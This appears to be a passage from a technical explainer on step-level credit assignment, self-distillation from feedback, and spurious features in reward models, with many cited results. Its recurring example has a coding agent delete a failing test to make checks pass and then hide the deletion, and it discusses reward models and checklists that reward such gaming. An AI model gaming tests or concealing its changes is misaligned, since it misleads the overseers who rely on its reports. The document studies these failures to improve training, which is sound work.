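A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, or SGPO, use marks to tell such failures apart. A judge model with access to a reference solution finds the first error in each attempt. If *s* is the share of steps before it, the reward for the failed attempt is:

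reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*s* − *γ*)))

Here *γ* is the share at which the reward is one half, and *β* sets how steeply the reward rises around it. With *β* = 10 and *γ* = 0.5, a twelve-step attempt that goes wrong at step 5 gets a reward of 0.16, and one that goes wrong at step 10 gets 0.92.

SGPO uses the mark to rank failed attempts, but it still assigns one advantage to each whole attempt. In a group containing only these two attempts, the second has a positive advantage, so training encourages all twelve of its steps, including the wrong one.

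In experiments with five models, SGPO's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks was 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher than GRPO's. The judge added at most 2.5% to training time, because Chen and colleagues used it only during the first three of twelve passes through the data.

SGPO helps little when failed attempts are short, disorganised or wrong from the start, because they contain little sound work to reward. If all attempts fail at the same relative point, they get equal rewards and the model again learns nothing from them. SGPO can also do worse than GRPO. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one model scored 40.6% before training, 36.7% after GRPO and 35.2% after SGPO with one of the judges.

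### Step-level and whole-trajectory comparisons for agents

Developers can also train agents on pairs of actions or trajectories, one preferred to the other. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the training program minimises:

loss = −log *σ*(*β* × [log(*π*(*a*<sup>+</sup>)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*a*<sup>+</sup>)) − log(*π*(*a*<sup>−</sup>)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*a*<sup>−</sup>))])

Here *a*<sup>+</sup> is the preferred text and *a*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives a text, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a fixed earlier version gives it. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

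If the pair consists of two whole trajectories, the rejected side contains all twelve steps of the failed payments attempt. In a step-level pair, both sides share the first six steps and differ only in what the agent does at step 7, so training leaves the first six out of the comparison. Such a pair resembles one of Winston's near misses, although two versions of one step can still differ in several respects.

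This approach began with mathematics. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes Step-DPO, a 2024 method that compares correct and incorrect continuations from the first wrong step, because wrong solutions often share long correct beginnings with right ones. In *GPO* (2025), focusing comparisons on critical steps improved results by about 1 to 7 percentage points over comparing whole answers.

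Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, compared both kinds of pairs on an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and using other tools. For each step of a failed attempt, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions, and a model acting as a process reward model scores them and the original action. If the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the program carries out the alternative and lets the original agent finish the task. It creates a training pair only if the agent succeeds.

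All the methods started from the same agent and drew on the same tasks. The last column gives the extra text needed to build one round of training pairs:

| Training | GAIA questions | XBench questions | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 35.9% | 23% | |
| Pairs of whole trajectories | 38.9% | 22% | 212 million |
| Pairs at every step | 38.9% | 25% | 141 million |
| Pairs at verified steps only | 49.5% | 29% | 168 million |

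Verified step pairs beat whole-trajectory pairs by 10.6 percentage points on GAIA and cost less to make. The GAIA set has only 103 questions, so the difference is about eleven questions. The step pairs also did more than mark the faulty step, because the stronger model had supplied good alternatives. When both actions in each pair came from the agent itself, the score was 42.7%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) cites a smaller figure from another method, in which pairing whole trajectories lowered the success rate by about 6.5%.

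### Scoring steps against a checklist

Verified pairs require a success, which may be rare early in training. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of a small agent's early attempts failed, but 72.2% of the actions in those failed attempts still provided a useful signal, such as a valid command or progress on the task.

The method scores each step against a checklist that a language model writes once for each type of task, before training. A step earns credit for revealing relevant information or completing part of the task, and loses credit if the environment can't carry it out. Most of the credit is for meeting conditions that no earlier step had met, so the agent gains less by repeating itself. No judge model runs during training, which saves compute.

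In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 92.0% of tasks with TRCA and 77.9% with GRPO. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, it succeeded in 78.4% with TRCA and 71.4% with GRPO. But GraphGPO, which also assigns credit to individual steps, reached 91.7% in ALFWorld and 75.5% in WebShop, so most of TRCA's advantage over GRPO does not depend on the checklist.

A checklist can also reward the wrong action, such as deleting the yen test if one item is "all remaining tests pass". When a group contains both successes and failures, TRCA also adds GRPO's usual whole-attempt advantage to every step, so harmless steps in a failed attempt still receive the failed attempt's penalty.

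### What wrong marks do

Even an unreliable marker would prevent most harmless steps from being penalised. In a failed twelve-step attempt with one faulty step, GRPO penalises the eleven harmless steps as well. A marker that picks out one step and is right half the time would penalise a single harmless step in half of such attempts, and none in the rest.

But GRPO's penalties on harmless steps partly cancel out when the same steps also appear in successful attempts. A marker's mistakes may not cancel if they follow a pattern. SOAP's designers observed that attempts to recover from an error often look worse than the error itself. A marker that regularly blames these recovery attempts would teach the agent to give up. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) warns of the same effect when a low score for a whole attempt penalises the corrections within it. To prevent this, it sets the advantage of successful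 corrections to zero when it would otherwise be negative.

Checking marks can matter more than collecting many of them. Li and colleagues got a GAIA score of 49.5% with 671 pairs they had verified by testing whether an alternative led to success. Skipping that test increased the number of pairs to 4,126 but lowered the score to 43.6%.

Another approach is to train the marker not to flag correct steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) bases most of the marker's reward for a failed trajectory on the product of two scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for catching wrong ones. If the marker labels every step as wrong, or every step as correct, one of the scores is zero and so is the product.

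### Does a mark narrow the prohibition?

ProcessBench and the reward just described both test whether a marker recognises sound work, not what an agent learns from the marks. SGPO, TRCA and Li and colleagues' study report mainly success rates for their trained models. Yang and colleagues also found that their model became more likely to write the corrections, even on new problems. That shows the model learned the replacement steps, but not that it kept using harmless steps in other situations.

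Misplaced blame may not show up in success rates. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, the program skipped scoring the steps and kept every alternative that led to success. This nearly tripled the number of pairs, to 1,967, but removed the safeguard against rejecting a sound action just because a better one existed, as with the tidying at step 9. The GAIA score fell by only one percentage point, to 48.5%. Either sound actions were rejected in few of the extra pairs, or training on those pairs did little damage that the test could detect.

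When a coding agent exceeds its length limit without ever using its memory-management tools, *SWE-MeM* (2026) penalises only the late steps at which the agent was running out of space and still did not use the tools. A developer would still need to test whether the agent uses them too often after this training.

### Faults in a combination of steps

Sometimes no single step should be marked as faulty. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to walk to a fridge, open it and take out an apple. None of these actions is worth much without the others. Estimates for individual steps are also noisy when the budget allows only a few continuations from each.

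Gao and colleagues therefore compare short groups of consecutive actions, as well as individual steps and whole trajectories. This suits a fault that several neighbouring steps create together. It suits the payments example less well if the developer objects to the combination of deleting a failing test and then concealing the deletion. These acts are at steps 7 and 12, so a group that contains both also contains the four harmless steps between them.

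A step-level pair can still capture this fault because the agent sees the whole history before it chooses step 12. Both sides of the pair would include the deletion, but the agent would disclose it only in the preferred report. The agent could then learn to disclose a deletion without learning to avoid every deletion or every report of success.

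## What does a written reason add to the mark?

Suppose the developer in the payments example marks step 7 as wrong and adds a reason: "It made the check pass by removing the check." A learner could not tell from the mark alone which property of the step was at fault. The reason mostly settles this. The fault was removing evidence of a bug, so deleting an obsolete file is still fine, but telling the test program to skip the yen test would be just as bad. The reason does not show whether the deletion would have been acceptable if the agent had asked.

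Written critiques can improve training considerably, but they can also name the wrong cause, give away the answer, or be too vague to change the right behaviour.

### From written notes to changed probabilities

The simplest way to use a reason is to show it to the agent before its next attempt. After a failed attempt, the agent in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) wrote a note about what went wrong, then read its last three notes before trying again. Over repeated trials it completed 130 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, adding the notes raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over showing the agent only its previous attempt. The notes don't change the model itself, so the agent loses the lesson when it loses the notes.

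Self-distillation builds the lesson into the model. It has four stages:

1. The model attempts the task without any feedback. In this role it is the "student".
2. A person, another model or the environment provides feedback on the attempt.
3. The same model goes through the attempt again with the feedback in its prompt. In this role it is the "teacher". It writes nothing new and only calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
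4. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In symbols, the program minimises:

loss = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> KL(*π*(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>) ‖ *π*(· | *x*, *f*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>))

*x* is the task, *f* is the feedback, and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the attempt before token *t*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed and adjusts only the student's.

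Suppose the payments agent has two possible tool calls at step 7, and treat each call as a single token:

| Tool call | Probability without the reason | Probability with the reason | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the yen test | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.08 |
| Reopen the function | 0.2 | 0.9 | +1.50 |

The loss at this step is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50, or about 1.36, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The last column works like an advantage, but unlike the advantage in GRPO, it can differ from token to token. If the reason does not change the agent's probability of reading the bug report at step 1, the value there is zero, whereas GRPO would give both steps −0.58.

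Suppose the agent could also tell the test program to skip the yen test. If training only penalises the marked step, the deletion, some of the probability it loses goes to skipping the test. A teacher that has understood the written reason will make both calls less likely, even though the agent never tried skipping the test.

### How well does it work?

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) called their version of this method SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. In one illustration, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions differ from the original answer at only a few tokens, where the end of the range needs to change.

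The researchers compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on 131 competitive programming questions. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, along with a correct solution if the model had found one in another attempt. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. On science questions and tool use, where the environment gave no written feedback, the teacher received one of the model's successful attempts instead. SDPO scored 70.2% on these tasks and GRPO scored 66.6%.

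Some of the gain came from the information in the feedback, regardless of which tokens it affected. When the researchers averaged the token advantages into a single number for each attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less than with separate values for each token. SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family.

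Later comparisons by other teams are less favourable. In one test of multi-step tool use, SDPO scored 30.8% and GRPO 31.6%. In ALFWorld, SDPO scored 33.3% and GRPO 75.3%, and in WebShop, a simulated shop, SDPO never succeeded. Long tasks seem to be the main difficulty, because an early mistake leads to later steps that a teacher with the feedback would never have reached. The teacher's assessment of those steps may then have little to do with the mistake.

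### Is it the place or the words?

One solution is to apply the feedback only where the agent went wrong. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, used this approach for its Composer 2.5 model in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an example in which an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. The one mistake hardly affects the final reward, so the training program inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and moves the student towards the teacher for that turn only. The reward for the whole attempt still applies. The announcement does not compare training with and without the hints, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

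*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does publish such comparisons. In this method, the model reads the whole record of its failed attempt, picks up to three faulty steps, and writes a correction for each. Training then changes only those steps. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 41.9% on a test of multi-step tool use. A competing method that writes feedback after every turn scored 28.3% and took more than twice as long per training step.

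That comparison changes the feedback's wording as well as its placement, because a model that has seen the whole record can write better feedback than one that has seen only the latest turn. In a cleaner test, Yeo and colleagues gave an agent the same message either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty step. Compared with an attempt without feedback, the message raised the success rate by 2.7 points when given at the start and by 8.7 points when given before the faulty step. On a second benchmark with simulated apps, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points.

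The content of the feedback also matters. On the tool-use test, HINT-SD scored 36.3% when the feedback was only the environment's own output, 41.9% when the model explained its own mistakes, and 48.6% when a stronger model explained them.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, separated the two effects more directly, using mathematics problems and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. A strong model wrote critiques of wrong solutions, each consisting of a short quotation of the faulty sentence and a reason why it was wrong. They then removed either the quotation or the reason and measured how much the critique changed the teacher's probabilities for the text just after the first error. To exclude changes that any critique would cause, they subtracted the effect of a critique written for a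 different problem.

The quotation mainly determined where the probabilities changed, and the reason determined whether they rose or fell. On the logic puzzles, a full critique lowered the likelihood of the text after the error by 0.62 standard deviations, relative to the text after sound sentences. The reason alone lowered it by 0.47, and the quotation alone by only 0.16. With a larger teacher, the full critique lowered it by 0.79, but the quotation alone raised it by 0.21. A quotation in a prompt doesn't indicate whether the quoted text should become more or less likely, so the model may take it as something to continue. In ordinary step-level training, the program turns the mark into a penalty.

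### Which feedback should the teacher see?

More feedback is not always better. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, studied five sources of feedback for agents: the environment's immediate reply to an action, the next observation, the rest of the trajectory, a successful trajectory, and the trajectory so far. They combined some of these, and also had language models write a diagnosis of the trajectory. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded after training with some of these sources:

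| What the teacher reads | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Immediate reply | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Next observation | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Rest of the trajectory | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| Immediate reply and a successful trajectory | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| Immediate reply, a successful trajectory and the rest of this one | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| Diagnosis by a strong model | 86.7% | 78.1% |
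| Diagnosis by a weaker model | 76.4% | 69.2% |

The immediate reply did better than even the strong model's diagnosis. This suggests a written explanation adds little when the environment makes the mistake obvious, as when it rejects an action. An explanation may add more when an action works as intended but is still wrong. In the payments example, the computer's reply to the deletion at step 7 would only confirm that the file is gone.

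The researchers also compared inserting the teacher's feedback at every step in WebShop with inserting it once for each group of steps in which the agent faced nearly the same situation. The success rates differed by 0.6 to 3.4 points, and neither option was consistently better, so the choice of source mattered more.

The weaker diagnoses came from a model the same size as the agent. Its context window was only about an eighth the size of the strong model's, and WebShop trajectories are long, so it may have missed the evidence it needed.

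### Feedback that repeats the mistake

Language models tend to repeat text already in their input, which can defeat a correction. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on tool calls that had just failed. After seeing the failed call and its error message, all six became more likely to write the same call again. When the models wrote their most likely next action, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. The error message sometimes made a model slightly less likely to repeat the call, but seeing the call itself had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

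SDPO has a similar problem. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the trained model's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. It also raised the share of the untrained teacher's new answers that got the same result as the failed attempt from 10% to 30%.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a critique can be worded to make use of the teacher's tendency to favour text the critique repeats. When their critic model quoted a wrong step and then corrected it, the teacher still favoured the wrong step. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct" about a sound step, the teacher shifted towards other phrasings and the sound step lost probability. It worked better for the critic to copy the sound steps word for word and replace the wrong one with a correct version. The teacher then favoured the sound steps and strongly disfavoured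 the wrong one.

In the payments example, such a critique would repeat steps 1 to 6 and continue with "reopen the function and remove the multiplication for yen", without mentioning the deletion. This gives the teacher a good alternative but leaves out the reason, so a model could not learn from it that skipping the test is also wrong.

### Hints that give away too much

Many self-distillation methods show the teacher a complete correct solution. Kara and Ersoy found that this made the teacher's predictions differ from the student's attempt at almost every token, even when the attempt was entirely correct, because the reference solution used different wording and a different approach. A model trained on their step-by-step critiques answered 35.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 30.6% for one trained on reference solutions and 19.7% for GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and each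 score is the method's best at any point in training.

The advantage of critiques over reference solutions may not be general. When Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 320 logic puzzles, critiques improved its accuracy on larger puzzles by 5.5 percentage points over GRPO, and reference solutions improved it by 5.8. Using both improved accuracy more than using either alone.

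For agents, a hint can contain information that the agent would otherwise have to find. Suppose the feedback on the payments attempt is "The multiplication is on line 40 of the price file." If the teacher has this in its prompt from the start, it doesn't need to search the code at step 2 and will be more likely to open the file immediately. The student doesn't have the hint, so if it copies the teacher, it learns to skip the search and guess. Inserting the hint only at step 5, after the agent has opened the file, would avoid teaching the student to skip the search.

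Li, Lyu and colleagues limit this kind of leak in their method, SERL, by using the teacher mainly to adjust the size of the ordinary GRPO advantage *A*:

new advantage = *A* × (1 − *α* + *α* × *w*)

The factor *w* depends on how the feedback changes a token's probability, within an upper and a lower limit. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 and *α* is 0.5, an advantage of −0.58 in a failed attempt becomes −0.64 for a deletion that the teacher strongly opposes and −0.52 for a step that it strongly supports. The feedback can strengthen or weaken a penalty but never turn it into encouragement. During training *α* falls to zero, so the penalty comes to depend on the reward alone. A smaller, separate part of the loss still moves the student's actions towards the teacher's.

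SERL used the same immediate feedback with which SDPO had scored 33.3% in ALFWorld, so the way the method used it made a large difference. *StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) also uses the reward to set the direction of each update. In its tests with search questions, plain self-distillation scored 5.8% with one model and 0.0% with another, while GRPO scored above 40% with both. Setting the direction by reward is safer, but it still penalizes harmless steps in a failed attempt, as GRPO does.

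### Vague and irrelevant feedback

"Be more careful with tests" applies to the payments attempt but doesn't identify what to change. A teacher that reads it might become less likely to delete the yen test, or less likely to touch tests at all, including running them at step 4. Error messages can also be unhelpful, because they describe a symptom and not its cause. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that such messages alone were not enough for effective training. Much of the lost performance came back when the teacher first identified which part of the attempt had caused the failure and what to learn from it.

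Feedback unrelated to the attempt seems to do less harm. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used SDPO to train models on users' next messages in 14,000 real conversations. Some of these messages are useful feedback, as when a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies "I said YES or NO only". Many others just move on to another topic. In the paper's examples, unrelated replies hardly changed the teacher's probabilities, so the model would learn almost nothing from them. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five measures of chat quality, instruction following and knowledge, which suggests that the irrelevant messages did little damage overall.

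### When the reason is wrong

A wrong reason is more dangerous because it can look as relevant as a right one. Suppose a critic model reads the payments attempt and writes, "The agent should not have changed files without asking." This would make the deletion less likely, but it would also discourage the edit at step 5, the tidying at step 9 and the new entry in the list of changes at step 10. A wrong reason can discourage every step that fits it, whereas a mark on the wrong step penalises only one harmless step. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to use critiques may learn to follow them even when they are incorrect.

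Models sometimes give in to false criticism. In an experiment described in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), researchers told GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 that their correct answers were wrong. Without any explanation, both models switched to a wrong answer about 30% of the time. When a critique from the benchmark accompanied the false verdict, they did so only 6% and 14% of the time. A critique without the verdict caused no such errors. Perhaps a reason gives a model something to check, whereas a bare "incorrect" leaves it to search for a fault that doesn't exist. But the protection depended on the kind of critique, and with another kind, GPT-5.2 still gave up 27% of its correct answers.

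These models were only answering questions, and nobody trained them on the false verdicts. But in self-distillation, a model's reaction to feedback becomes the training target, so if the teacher abandons a correct answer, the student learns to do the same.

Maniparambil and colleagues came closest to testing training on mistaken reasons when they had models criticise their own work. The critiques were often poor, even though the models could see a correct solution. When asked for the errors in a logic puzzle, a 1.7-billion-parameter model listed five and then described each as correct. It quoted something within five sentences of a real error in only about a fifth of its critiques, compared with around three fifths for the strong model.

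Self-criticism was still useful in training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a method that already used reference solutions scored 56.7% on larger puzzles. Adding the model's own critiques raised the score to 59.3%, while adding a stronger model's critiques raised it to 60.6%. The design probably limited the harm from wrong critiques, because it used critiques only on attempts with wrong answers, changed only the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it, and kept only the changes that made the model's original text less likely. A wrong critique could therefore discourage a short piece of sound reasoning but not the rest of the attempt.

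*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a critique helps before the model learns from it. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model receives a short description of the issue and how to fix it, then tries again. It learns only if an automatic check confirms that at least some of the new attempts are correct. If all of them are correct, training compares them with the earlier failures.

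Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, the model trained with MulFeRL averaged 46.3%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 38.8% for SDPO. MulFeRL also makes extra attempts at the hardest problems, so the critiques may not account for all of the improvement.

This protection depends on the quality of the check. If the check only requires all remaining tests to pass, the false critique "The yen test is faulty" can lead the agent to delete the test, and the model then learns to delete it.

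## What does a reward model learn when two answers differ in many ways?

Developers also train language models on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores than the rejected ones, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well. Each rejected answer is a negative example, but the choice alone does not show which differences between the two answers mattered.

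### Three explanations for the same choices

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the scores of two answers, then:

P(*A* is preferred to *B*) = exp(*r*(*A*)) / (exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

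Suppose a reward model scores answers by adding up two features, length and correctness, each multiplied by a weight. In every training pair, one answer is one unit longer and one unit more correct than the other, and labellers choose it 88% of the time. The model fits these choices best when the two weights add up to 2, however it divides the 2 between them:

| Weights (length, correctness) | Predicted share choosing the longer, more correct answer | Predicted share choosing a long wrong answer over a short right one | Loss on a tie |
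|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% | 1.13 |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% | 0.81 |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% | 0.69 |

The three models rank every training pair the same way but differ in how they rank a long wrong answer against a short right one. More training pairs of the same kind would not remove this difference. If both weights start at zero, they receive the same updates and end at (1, 1), so the model gives the long wrong answer and the short right one the same score.

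Length is a spurious feature here because it accompanies the quality being rewarded but isn't the reason for the label. The same confusion could arise with the payments agent's reports. An honest report is longer than a false claim of success because it has to explain that the yen test still fails, so a reward model could learn to prefer long reports.

A single tie can settle the matter. Suppose a labeller compares two equally correct answers, one of them a unit longer, and judges them equally good. If *m* is the difference between their scores and *σ* is the function that turns a difference into a probability, the loss on this tie is:

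tie loss = −½ × [log *σ*(*m*) + log *σ*(−*m*)]

This is smallest when *m* is zero, so the weight on length must be zero too. Of all the weights that fit the original pairs, only (0, 2) also fits the tie. A pair of equally long answers that differ in correctness would also work, because only one feature differs, as in the near misses that Winston's program learned from.

### Accurate predictions, useless robots

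A developer would normally check a reward model by testing it on comparisons it has not seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how little this can guarantee. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
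|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. During such an approach, the spoon's distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position both get smaller, so the reward model could learn to reward a smaller signed difference instead of a smaller distance. But the signed difference becomes negative behind the mouth, so such a model gives a higher reward to a spoon behind the person's head than to one in the mouth, and the robot did move the spoon towards the back of the head.

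In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model scored this behavior at 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the behavior of a robot trained on the true reward. Removing irrelevant features, such as the speed of each joint, from the reward model's input improved the robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed.

The unseen comparisons did not expose these errors because they came from the same source as the training data. Maximising the learned reward pushes a robot towards whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that appeared in neither set. Tien and colleagues found that even reward models with more than 99% accuracy sometimes produced poor behaviour.

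### Length, lists and exclamation marks

Language models have similar problems with style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines reward models' reliance on length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. It tests each feature by altering an answer to have more of it and checking whether the model's preferences differ from people's. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds to this list the number of paragraphs, bold text, and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

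Style can strongly affect which answer a reward model prefers. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model in the standard way and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons at three levels of difficulty. It chose the better answer in 91.3% of the easy comparisons. In the hard ones, where style is a poor guide to quality, it did so only 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

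Collecting more data does not remove the bias if the new data come from the same source. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways the bias can arise. The chosen answers may be longer on average, so length predicts the choice directly. Or length may be correlated with a quality that matters. For example, the chosen answer may be longer when it is much more accurate and shorter when it is only slightly more accurate. The reward model then attributes some of the effect of accuracy to length, even if chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average.

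The damage from spurious correlations varies with the task and the training method. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares models trained on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contain a spurious correlation, and finds that they "often but not always" do worse at 90%.

### Rewriting an answer twice

To measure how much one feature affects a reward model's score, a researcher can ask a language model to change that feature and compare the scores before and after. But the language model may change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected spelling mistakes, whatever they asked it to change.

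Their solution is to have the editor reverse its own change and compare the two rewritten versions with each other. Both have been through the editor, so both have correct spelling. For an answer that originally has the feature:

effect of the feature = score after two rewrites − score after one rewrite

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not matter. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. The editor rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When the editor changed the start back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

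The method assumes that the editor's side effects are the same in both directions and that they affect the score separately from the feature. Both assumptions can fail. An editor may add useful facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, and the resulting difference in score would look like an effect of length.

On several leading reward models, rewriting answers twice gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than comparing the average scores of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported preference for length may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons, since long answers may also be better. One reward model designed to reduce this preference had improved less than it seemed, and may have begun to penalise complexity instead.

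### Changing one quality at a time

Edited answers can also serve as training data, as in Crome, a method described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025). A language model first lists the qualities that should determine which answer is better, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one quality while changing as little else as possible. Each edited answer forms a pair with its original, and the reward model learns to prefer the better of the two.

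An edit can still have side effects, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore adds ties, pairing two answers with a question that neither addresses. For example, two answers about currency conversion are equally useless to someone asking how to water a cactus, but they differ in length and layout. The tie loss penalises the reward model if it prefers the longer one. Some ties use the edited pairs, so they also counteract the side effects of editing.

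Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering conversation, safety and reasoning. A 9-billion-parameter model that reads both answers together chose correctly 87.8% of the time with Crome and 81.2% with ordinary training. RRM, an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs, reached 82.5%. The largest improvement over RRM was on safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%.

Crome was also more accurate than the other methods under 21 of 23 changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. On difficult conversations, however, a version of Crome that scores each answer separately got 65.8%, compared with 69.2% for RRM.

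Every version of Crome that included ties did better than one with edited pairs alone. Ties with irrelevant questions gave the highest average on RewardBench, but on the test with paraphrases and irrelevant text, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style.

The developer doesn't have to know which spurious features the reward model might use. Srivastava and colleagues proved, for an idealised case, that the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of such features. But Crome still depends on the list of qualities. If the list includes "all tests pass" and leaves out "does not hide evidence of a bug", Crome could teach a reward model to prefer the attempt in which the payments agent deleted the yen test.

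### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

DynaCF uses edited answers only to decide how much to trust each original pair. Fixed rules remove surface features from the chosen answer, such as formatting and stock phrases, while keeping its content. If this greatly reduces the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, the model was relying on style, and the pair gets less weight in training:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

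The sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the model now prefers the rejected answer. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1.2 points with its bold text and greeting, and by 0.5 points without them. The sensitivity is 0.7, so the pair gets 0.3 of its usual weight.

On the hard comparisons, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on the easy comparisons hardly changed. When Liu and colleagues instead calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model got only 38.5% of the hard comparisons right, less than with no weights. At that point the model had not yet learned which features to rely on, so its sensitivity indicated little about which pairs would mislead it later.

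DynaCF adds no new comparisons, so it needs some pairs in the data that are not misleading. In the example with length and correctness, every pair is confounded in the same way, so giving all of them less weight would not help to choose between (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

### Which ties are worth adding?

A tie changes a model only if the model is not already indifferent. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculated how hard each tie pushes:

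push = (*β*/2) × tanh(*m*/2) × *d*

Here *d* is the difference in spurious features between the two answers, *m* is the difference between the model's scores for them, and *β* is a constant that sets the scale of the scores. The push is zero when *m* is zero. For the same *d*, the push from a tie is 7.6 times as strong when *m* = 2 as when *m* = 0.2.

This suggests an easy rule for choosing ties, which is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score a large pool of ties, and keep those with the biggest score differences. The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, no other rule based only on these differences is expected to reduce reliance on spurious features more. The proof holds only for small changes. An individual tie can even increase that reliance, because training adjusts the weights on other features when the weight on one changes.

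They tested the rule on a 1-billion-parameter language model with two tasks. In one, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some random variation determine which hotel is better, but during training, seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, also predict the better hotel. In the other, the model should prefer the safe answer to a question, but during training the safe answer usually has more emojis. In the tests, the irrelevant features instead predict the worse hotel or the unsafe answer.

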